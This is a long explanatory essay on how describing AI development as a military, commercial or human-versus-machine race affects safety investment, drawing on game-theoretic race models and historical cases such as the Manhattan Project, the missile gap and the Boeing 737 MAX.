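# Military, economic and human-versus-machine competition as framings of AI development, and their effect on safety

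## Three ways of describing AI development as a contest

Politicians, executives and journalists often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest. The contest may be between states, usually the United States and China, between the companies that build and sell AI systems, or between machines and human minds. Researchers have warned since at least 2017 that these descriptions may themselves do harm, chiefly by persuading people that there is no time for caution. But the rivalries may exist regardless of how people describe them, in which case better wording would change little.

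A framing is a way of describing a situation that makes some facts and choices more prominent than others. Framings of AI development can affect safety priorities, meaning the time, money, staff, testing, release conditions, rules and cooperation that people devote to preventing harm from AI. A headline about how a new AI model "extends America's lead over China" may be accurate, but it draws attention to the gap between the two countries and away from whether anyone checked the model for dangerous behaviour.

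### The military, economic and cognitive framings

The military framing presents AI development as an arms race or a struggle for supremacy between states. In 2025, for example, US Senator Ted Cruz announced a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" by saying that the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a study of race talk as an argument against regulation.

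In an arms race, rivals build up weapons or capabilities mainly in response to each other. Two countries that spend heavily on AI because each expects it to make its factories more productive are not in an arms race, however fast the spending grows. Arms races often grow out of a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive steps look threatening to the other and provoke a response. For instance, a country might train AI systems to find security holes in its own computer networks, and a neighbour would have good reason to worry because the same systems can find holes in other countries' networks.

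The military framing gets much of its force from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a term popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If coming second means permanent subordination, almost any sacrifice to come first looks reasonable. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea caught on in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, together with the beliefs that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the intellectual work people do) was close and would arrive suddenly. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* finds the same idea, under other names, in American arguments for a large national AI project.

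AI development may not be a contest with a single winner. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicted an AI arms race but compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine more than to a weapon. It therefore expected many races among many countries over different military uses, rather than a single face-off between the United States and China.

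The economic framing presents AI development as a market contest in which a small lead brings most of the sales or profit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, likens the field to a "winner-take-all" contest in which "the first to achieve key capabilities captures disproportionate rewards". The reference entry *AI race* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, attributes this structure to feedback loops that magnify the benefits of being first. For example, more customers might bring in more revenue, which pays for a better model, which attracts more customers.

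Economic competition can produce a race to the bottom, in which companies cut safeguards because each fears losing ground to those that cut first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes one company reducing its safety testing to release sooner, which puts pressure on the others to match it. Once they have all done so, every company is investing less in safety than it would like and taking more risk, while their relative positions are about the same as before.

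The cognitive framing presents AI development as machines matching, beating or replacing human thinking. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems and asked whether we should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". People who reject that future often still compare humans with machines. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that two leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called complete automation unfulfilling and dangerous. They said a key role for people would be deciding what is worth doing, which still divides tasks between machines and humans.

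This third framing is less obviously connected to haste. Releasing a machine sooner does not help anyone stay ahead of machines, and the open letter used the comparison to argue for slowing down. But the framings reinforce one another. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), an editorial in the journal *Nature*, contends that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for control of it. If that is right, a warning about machines that outthink people can become an argument for building them before a rival does.

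Speakers mix the three framings freely. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), which proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, describes "three overlapping lenses: commercial, national, and human". These correspond only roughly to the economic, military and cognitive framings. Under the commercial lens, for example, the statement presents competition as good because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

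### Competition and its description

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. These risks included corner-cutting on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They wrote that the race rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, with companies competing for a limited pool of talented researchers and states such as China announcing ambitions for global leadership.

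The distinction has practical consequences. Where the narrative causes the harm, a change of language could reduce it. Where competition causes the harm, a company that stops saying "race" still loses customers to a faster rival, and the remedy has to be something that alters the incentives, such as a rule that binds both companies. Competition and its description can combine in at least four ways:

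- The race is real and people name it. Two companies bid for the same researchers, and both tell their investors that they are in a race.
- The race is real and nobody names it. Each company shortens its safety tests whenever the other announces a model, while both talk in public only about helping their customers. Polite language protects no one here.
- The race is imagined. A government hurries to beat a foreign project that does not exist, or that is far smaller than its officials believe.
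- The naming partly creates the race. One government declares that it is racing. Officials abroad take the declaration as evidence of intent and fund a programme of their own, after which the original declaration is true.

The last case is a security dilemma that starts with how people describe AI development. Sociologists call the general principle the Thomas theorem: if people define a situation as real, it is real in its consequences. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of Cambridge essays that apply a similar idea to AI. CNAS (2019) had gone further, arguing that falling behind was less of a danger to each country than the perception of a race, which would make everyone rush out unsafe systems. That was a forecast of how governments would behave, so it needs to be checked against what they did.

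Evaluating the word "race" takes more than checking whether it is accurate. The word can lead people to make worse decisions even if it describes AI development accurately, or have no effect on their decisions even if it doesn't.

### Five ways a description could change a decision

Suppose that a developer has finished training a model and its safety staff ask for another month of testing before release. A competitor may release a similar model in the meantime. Leaving aside the month's lost sales, the developer should wait if

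(q₀ − q₁) × H > r × L

Here q₀ is the chance of a serious accident if the model is released today, q₁ is the chance after another month of testing, and H is the cost of the accident. The delay raises the chance of losing the lead by r, and losing it would cost L. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra month cuts the chance of an accident from 3% to 2% and that the accident would cost $10 billion. The extra month then saves an expected $100 million. If the delay adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing a lead worth $500 million, its expected cost is only $50 million, so the developer should test.

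Waiting can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, but it can also reduce risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) draws on work by Geist and Lohn suggesting that the riskiest time comes immediately after AI makes something new possible, a "break-in period" in which errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. Geist and Lohn were concerned with military uses of AI, but if the pattern holds more widely, the first extra month of testing is worth more than a later one.

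A framing can change what a developer believes about its rivals. Constant talk of a race suggests that the competitor is close behind and will not wait. If this raises the developer's estimate of r from 10% to 30%, the delay seems to cost $150 million and the developer releases the model today, although the competitor has done nothing new.

How much beliefs about a rival's intentions matter depends on the kind of contest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so these beliefs don't affect its choice. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the contest between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, a race between both 2, and holding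 back alone 1. Restraint is then the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one half. A description of the contest that lowers a side's estimate of that chance from 60% to 40% reverses its decision. If two companies face the same structure, whether the safety staff get a month for testing may depend on whether management thinks the competitor is also testing.

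The framing can change how bad losing seems. A delay that puts some sales at risk under the economic framing might, under the military one, give a hostile power control of the future. If L rises from $500 million to $2 billion and r returns to 10%, the delay costs $200 million, twice what the testing is worth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

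A good objection to this reasoning is that a technology powerful enough to make L enormous may also cause enormous accidents, so H should rise along with L. This is close to Katzke and Futerman's central argument, that the assumptions which might motivate the United States to race also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. The military framing favours haste only if people apply its assumptions to one side of the inequality and not the other.

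Describing AI development as a race can change what counts as progress. A 2023 report from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, argues that race talk values raw scale and disregards other indicators. A developer that tracks model size, test scores and release dates will see no progress in an extra month of safety testing, and will never consider how much the testing reduced risk. Chatham House also raises the possibility that ethical principles survive only as a means of getting ahead. The developer would then keep the month of testing only as long as safety seemed to sell. *Against the new space race* makes a related complaint, that comparisons with the race to the Moon favour narrow, short-term economic interests over broader, longer-term needs.

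The framing can change who decides. Officials expect a say in a release framed as a matter of national security, while the sales department expects one if the release is framed as a matter of market share. The *Nature* editorial argues that the picture of an all-powerful machine lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and exclude other communities. Two groups with the same estimates of risk could still disagree about when to release, since one may get most of the gain from an early release while the other bears most of the harm from an accident.

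Finally, a framing can justify a choice already made. A developer that set its release date months ago to suit an investor meeting may tell its safety staff "we cannot let China win" because that sounds more respectable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds that US policymakers routinely invoke the race with China to support light regulation at home. People who opposed regulation anyway can make this argument in the same words as people who believe it. Even when the framing did not shape the speaker's view, it may persuade an undecided board member or legislator and so have a considerable effect on the outcome.

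### Telling the framing's effect from the competition's

Race talk tends to be most common where competition is strongest, so finding more of it alongside less testing is weak evidence that the talk reduces testing. Let S(c, f) be the amount of safety work people do at competition level c under framing f. The effect of the framing is the difference between S(high, neutral) and S(high, race), or between S(low, neutral) and S(low, race). The effect of competition is the difference between S(low, neutral) and S(high, neutral). Historical cases usually show a change from S(low, neutral) to S(high, race), which combines the two effects.

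An experiment can separate the effects of competition from those of framing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' choices depended on their opponent's earlier behaviour and on their own position, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This is evidence about competition, which, according to the paper, changes the strategic value of taking a risk. To isolate framing, researchers would keep the payoffs, the opponent and the information the same, tell some players that they are in a race and others that they are developing a technology, and compare how often each group chooses the safe option. Such a test could miss effects that take years to build up or that work by changing who takes part in decisions.

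In real decisions, the effect of the description is easiest to separate from the effect of the rivalry when only one of them changes. If the developer cancels its month of testing after a speech about national supremacy, with no news of the competitor, the speech is a plausible cause. The cause is much harder to identify if the competitor released its model that morning. Cases in which people wrongly believed they were in a race are useful because there was no actual rival to put pressure on them. Even then, the mistaken belief may have come from faulty intelligence, before anyone spoke of a race.

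Dates and private papers are the best evidence of whether a developer used the race argument only as a justification. If internal records show that the developer set the release date before anyone mentioned China, or if its press statements emphasize the race but its minutes hardly mention it, the argument probably did not produce the decision. The same is true if the developer keeps to its decision after the stated reason proves false, for example by refusing to delay a release by a month even after learning that its competitor is a year behind.

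## Historical cases: what belief in a race did to caution

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield argues that the United States has twice rushed to build nuclear weapons to keep up with an enemy that had decided not to race. Belfield worries that people concerned about AI could make the same mistake by backing a crash programme to beat a foreign project that doesn't exist. The essay relies mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Archival historians confirm the outline but differ from the essay on several details.

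### The atomic bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that Germany might build an atomic bomb and to urge American research. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium nucleus, and Szilard, a Jewish refugee, had good reason to fear what Hitler would do with a bomb.

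This fear was reasonable for the first few years. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, judges that the United States and Germany were in similar positions until 1942. That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had seen no intelligence about German work. He assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew, an assumption that also supported speeding up his own programme. At about the same time, as the United States moved from research to production, Germany dropped out of the race. The Germans had decided that they could not spare the immense effort a bomb would take, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

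The Americans learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, claims that Churchill's government withheld this conclusion from the Americans. Wellerstein finds that the British shared it, and quotes a January 1944 memo in which General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, declined to treat the British view as final. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945.

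Groves had a point, since failing to find a project does not prove that none exists. In the terms of the testing decision described earlier, he thought the loss L from a Nazi bomb was so large that even a tiny chance r of coming second justified carrying on. His standard was almost impossible to meet, because no spy could have reduced r to zero.

Meanwhile, the purpose of the project was changing. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told congressmen in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In March 1944, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat heard Groves remark that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls asking to leave once it was evident that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He was the only scientist to quit on these grounds, and he sailed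 for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

Rotblat gathered from conversations with colleagues that the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Belfield repeats Ellsberg's claim that a threat of deportation kept Rotblat quiet. In Rotblat's own account, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of spying, conceded it was worthless, and still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Whichever account is right, security officials prevented the one person who had acted on the new information from discussing it with the others.

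Some kinds of caution survived. The project's physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so before testing a bomb they did calculations to satisfy themselves that it would not. But at no point did anyone with authority have to ask whether the project should continue now that its original justification had gone.

Belfield makes the stronger claim that the mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. He suggests that the prospects for international control might have been much better if the weapons had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. This is speculative, because it assumes that no government would have made a serious attempt to build them in the late 1940s. Belfield also accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew.

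### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the Sputnik satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap", a period when the Soviet Union would have enough ICBMs to destroy most American bombers on the ground while the United States still had few missiles of its own.

Estimates of the Soviet force for 1961 differed greatly. The table takes the 1960 forecasts from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memo written for a senior CIA official. Ellsberg gave The Real News Network the figure attributed to General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force. The September 1961 figures come from the State Department's edition of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate intelligence agencies prepared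 after receiving new evidence. The later counts come from Burr's *The Air Force versus Hollywood* (2010) and Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

| Source of the figure | Date | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 1960 | 200 |
| CIA | 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy | 1960 | 50 |
| General Power, according to Ellsberg | August 1961 | 1,000 |
| Revised joint estimate | September 1961 | 10–25 |
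| Air Force dissent from that estimate | September 1961 | about 50 |
| Burr | later count | 16 |
| Day, and Ellsberg | later count | 4 |

Belfield dates the correction to an estimate of 7 June 1961 and, following Ellsberg, gives the count of Soviet ICBMs as four. But the agencies revised that June estimate in September, and the revised figure was not four either. Correcting these errors doesn't make the missile gap real, because the United States had about forty operational ICBMs by then, more than any of the later counts of Soviet ones.

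Ellsberg went further and concluded that the Soviet leaders could not have been bent on world conquest, because they had passed up their only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. The September estimate suggests a less comforting explanation, which is that Moscow had built few first-generation missiles because they were cumbersome and was waiting for a better model. The agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, and predicted 75–125 launchers by mid-1963. Burr puts the actual number at 122. The agencies also estimated that the Soviet Union already had 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe. The Soviet Union was a real rival, although the Americans had misjudged the timing and target of its missile buildup.

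Several groups had reasons to prefer high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes how the Air Force gained institutionally from inflated estimates and Democrats gained politically from quoting them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also wanted Americans to believe them, and boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". Until January 1960, the Defense Department gave Congress figures for how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, which listeners easily mistook for how many it would build. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 despite a CIA briefing that July. Day points out that the briefing did not settle the matter, because definitive satellite evidence came only in late 1961.

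The American build-up continued after the evidence came. Ellsberg recalls that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought he could not really justify more than about 400 of the new Minuteman missiles but expected Congress to impeach him if he bought fewer than 1,000. The United States chose 1,000. According to Ellsberg, an interagency group that studied the new estimates asked whether American forces were still adequate but never whether they were too large.

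The clearest effect on safety was in the Air Force's experiments, from 1958, with keeping nuclear-armed B-52 bombers constantly aloft so that some would survive a missile attack on their bases. Civilian leaders were cautious at first. An Atomic Energy Commissioner wanted to confine the first trial to one base in case of a crash, and President Eisenhower did not allow the bombers to carry nuclear weapons until several weeks into the trial. By 1961 the flights were routine.

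Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) counts five crashes of these bombers between 1961 and 1968. After the first, in North Carolina, a government engineer concluded that only one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, as Bateman recounts in *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*. The engineer also judged this type of bomb not safe enough for airborne alert. The Air Force ended the flights in January 1968, the day after a crash in Greenland scattered plutonium over the ice.

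The fear of Soviet missiles led the Air Force to accept a greater risk of accidents. The exaggeration itself is harder to blame, because the flights continued for more than six years after the numbers were corrected. By then the Soviet Union did have a substantial missile force, although better warning systems and the Minuteman had reduced the need for bombers in the air.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

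In 1982 Japan announced a ten-year government project to build "fifth-generation" computers that would think, talk and respond to voice commands. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the plan as a multibillion-dollar effort to leapfrog American technology and compared it to the American Moon programme. The project turned out to be much smaller. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at 54 billion yen, about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers.

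The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, announced its own programme in *Strategic Computing* (1983). Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes a ten-year, billion-dollar initiative, which makes it more than twice as expensive as the Japanese project. AIWS, an AI policy initiative, calls it a response to Japan. But Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* reports that many of those involved saw the Soviet military threat as the larger issue, so the Japanese project may have been more an opportunity to launch the programme than the reason for it.

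An American paper from the 1980s, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) has made available, reports almost unanimous agreement that the United States must keep its technical dominance in computing for national security. It adds that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by focusing attention on the need for faster progress. Competition with Japan gave researchers who already wanted more money for computing an argument that could help them get it.

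Neither country built a thinking machine. American experts who saw the Japanese computer in 1989 were impressed, but it advanced AI less than they had expected. The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) named the training of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers as one benefit of the Japanese project. Tokyo Weekender also credits it with 382 patents and considerable progress in parallel processing, which divides a calculation among many processors. The American programme met some specific targets but missed its overall goals, according to AIWS. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, notes that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web during the same period with virtually no financial support.

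This contest caused no known disaster, and it offers little evidence about safety testing because the machines were not capable enough to need much. But it discouraged candour about what the technology could do. DARPA planned a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy. Robert Kahn, who led the agency's computing work, thought it foolish to promise particular applications of such uncertain research. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes director Robert Cooper's success in selling the programme to Washington largely to his willingness to make those promises.

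### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

Boeing, by contrast, was right to see its rival as a threat. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its short-haul jet. The next summer American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus planes. Boeing shelved the idea of a new aircraft and instead put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design, because this was quicker and cheaper.

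The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor triggered the software, and the two resulting crashes killed 346 people.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final report, published in September 2020, that financial pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training for pilots, which gave the company a strong reason to play down anything new about the aircraft. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic, but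 Boeing went on assuming that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2018 a senior manager at the factory warned that exhausted workers were making mistakes and urged Boeing to halt production, but the company kept the line running.

This is a race to the bottom in a single company, and changing the language would probably have done little to prevent it. But competition alone was not enough to cause it. Airbus faced the same pressure without a comparable design failure, partly because its plane sat higher off the ground, which made larger engines easier to fit. The committee also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration, which had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. A regulator that insisted on seeing the 2012 result could have prevented the crashes despite the commercial pressure.

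The haste was a mistake even commercially. US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

### The Moon race

The Americans were right to think they had a competitor. The Soviet government approved a crewed Moon landing in 1964, although it later denied having tried. Both countries lost crews in 1967. On 27 January a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen above normal air pressure, and the crew could not open the inward-opening hatch in time. In April the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed. Soviet managers had put him on board even though none of the spacecraft's uncrewed tests had gone to plan.

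Schedule pressure contributed to both accidents but does not fully explain them. NASA used pure oxygen because it made capsules lighter and simpler, and had come to regard it as normal after using it safely in earlier ones. NASA did not classify the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty on the day of the Apollo fire. It bans nuclear weapons from orbit, rules out national claims to the Moon and requires countries to help one another's astronauts in an emergency. In July 1975 an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz, using equipment that engineers from the two countries had designed together.

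The Moon race shows that rivals can agree on rules while they are still competing, although people who cite it as a model for AI usually have its speed in mind. However, the Outer Space Treaty left each country free to take whatever risks it liked with its own crews, and the joint Apollo-Soyuz flight took place six years after the Americans had won. NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire is more encouraging evidence for caution. It flew no astronauts for about 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and it still landed on the Moon before the end of the decade. The delay set NASA back much less than people in a hurry might have expected, partly because the Soviet programme had also stopped for repairs.

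### Cases picked with hindsight

Belfield chose the bomb and the missile gap because they were cases of mistaken belief in a race, so they can't show how common such mistakes are. When readers pointed this out, he agreed and said he had meant to offer a cautionary tale. He also mentions an error in the opposite direction. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four.

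Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, the Air Force's think tank, during the missile gap, attempted a more systematic count in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He collected 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that US defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971. The middle of the predicted range was too high in only two of them, and the top of the range reached the true number in only nine. The officials may have been overcorrecting for the missile gap, but the tally is still strong evidence against the idea that governments always exaggerate their rivals' strength.

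Wohlstetter also disputed the assumption that exaggeration leads to haste, since a government may give up if a rival seems too far ahead to catch. This is a fair objection to any simple rule, but Americans did not give up in 1942 or 1957. His figures also concern the size of forces, so they can't show whether an accurate belief in a race makes people any more careful than a false one. The 737 MAX suggests that it may not. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Belfield and a co-author later adopted a more useful standard from the political scientist Charles Glaser, which is whether a build-up suits a country's security situation. By that standard, a country can be in a real race and still respond badly.

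Separating the effect of believing in a race from other causes is harder still. The Manhattan Project had no German competitor after 1942, but the world war would have pushed its scientists to hurry whatever they believed about Germany's bomb program. The missile gap coincided with Sputnik and a presidential election, and historians cannot know how events would have gone with calmer press coverage.

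Comparing behaviour before and after a belief collapsed partly avoids this problem. In 1944 and again in 1961, the Americans received good evidence that their rival was far behind, but both programmes continued. By then, budgets, careers and new strategic aims were enough to sustain them. Accurate information about a rival is therefore likely to be most useful before a project begins. Stopping later is still possible. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

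## Formal models of developers racing

A formal model lets researchers vary the conditions of a race, whereas historians can't observe how the missile gap would have gone with calmer officials. A modeller writes down what each developer wants and knows, works out what self-interested developers would do, and then changes one assumption at a time. A framing could plausibly change several of these assumptions, such as how bad it would be to lose.

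### A leader and a laggard

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later papers extend or dispute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

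A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity, e, is how bad a team thinks a rival's safe victory would be. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The paper excludes higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know who is ahead, and that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by d. The laggard can win only if its safety level is more than d below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard has two options:

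- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard then gets 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader by setting its own safety just below s − d. The laggard wins and its AI works with a probability of about s − d, so this option is worth about s − d.

Undercutting is better if s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore be as careful as it likes up to d/e, but if it goes any higher the laggard will overtake it. It chooses d/e, or total safety if d/e is more than 1, which is the formula in the paper. For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

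| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (d/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The technology and the teams' abilities are identical in all three rows. If a description of the contest persuades a team that losing would be a catastrophe rather than a disappointment, it can turn a safe project into one that will probably end in disaster. The military framing is the most obvious way to raise e, but a start-up might react similarly if its investors insist that the market has room for only one company.

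Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but only the laggard's appears in the derivation. However friendly the leader feels, it always prefers to win, because its lead allows it to win with a safer AI than the laggard's. If an American speech about dominating the world through AI frightens a Chinese competitor, it could therefore make the leading American developer less careful, even if nobody in America takes the speech seriously.

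### What the teams know

In the paper's other scenarios, teams know only their own capability or know nobody's, including their own. A laboratory may not know its own capability because it knows what resources it has but not how hard the problem is. The table gives the chance of disaster in each scenario, calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. The most a team could gain by dropping all precautions is therefore half that range.

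| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a team that knows its rival is just ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer together. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

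The finding about information in *Racing to the Precipice* depends on an extreme assumption, that the smallest advantage guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a small lead improves the odds of winning but does not guarantee it. Revealing capabilities then leads rivals to compete less if they turn out to be far apart and harder if they turn out to be close. Unless small leads are nearly decisive, the reduction in competition tends to outweigh the increase, and openness makes the race safer.

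In the same model, races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. This suggests that a framing can also do harm by convincing developers that a few months' advantage will decide everything, because that belief gives them a reason to cut corners on safety whether or not it is true.

The effect of hostility also depends on how close the competitors are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use the technology until it has caught up, but an intensely hostile one may use it earlier.

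### Two games with different remedies

Much of the argument about AI races uses simpler models, in which each developer either takes care or races. The table below shows each developer's payoffs, given its own choice and its rival's.

An assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, coordination game or trust dilemma:

| | Rival takes care | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | 4 | 0 |
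| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

A prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival takes care | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 5 | 2 |

The two games differ only in the payoff for racing while the rival takes care. Let p be the chance that the rival takes care. In the assurance game, taking care has an expected payoff of 4p and racing has one of 3p + 2(1 − p), so taking care is better if p is above 2/3. (The threshold was one half in the earlier example for Katzke and Futerman's argument, because a developer that took care alone still got 1.) In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 4p for any possible p, so each developer does better by racing, although both would be better off if both took care.

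To avoid a race, two developers in an assurance game each need good reason to believe that the other will be careful, which inspections or even a frank conversation might provide. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing for certain that the rival will be careful only makes racing more attractive, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by fining whoever races.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when each game applies to two countries. Exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is worth A to the country that gets there first and B to the other. A country that develops carefully while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from accidents, misuse or war. Accelerating against a careful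 rival raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x, so the contest is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and an assurance game if the cost c is larger.

Suppose that A is 100, c is 10 and x is 0.3. If coming second is worth 60, accelerating against a careful rival gains 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than c, and two countries that trust each other can both be careful. If officials come to think that second place is worth only 20, the gain rises to 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is more than c, and the contest becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A framing that makes second place look worse can therefore weaken trust and also create a situation in which trust no longer helps.

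### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that people who think a country should race often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes that framing. Root's formal analysis in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma, played between the United States and China, in which cooperation would produce the most growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

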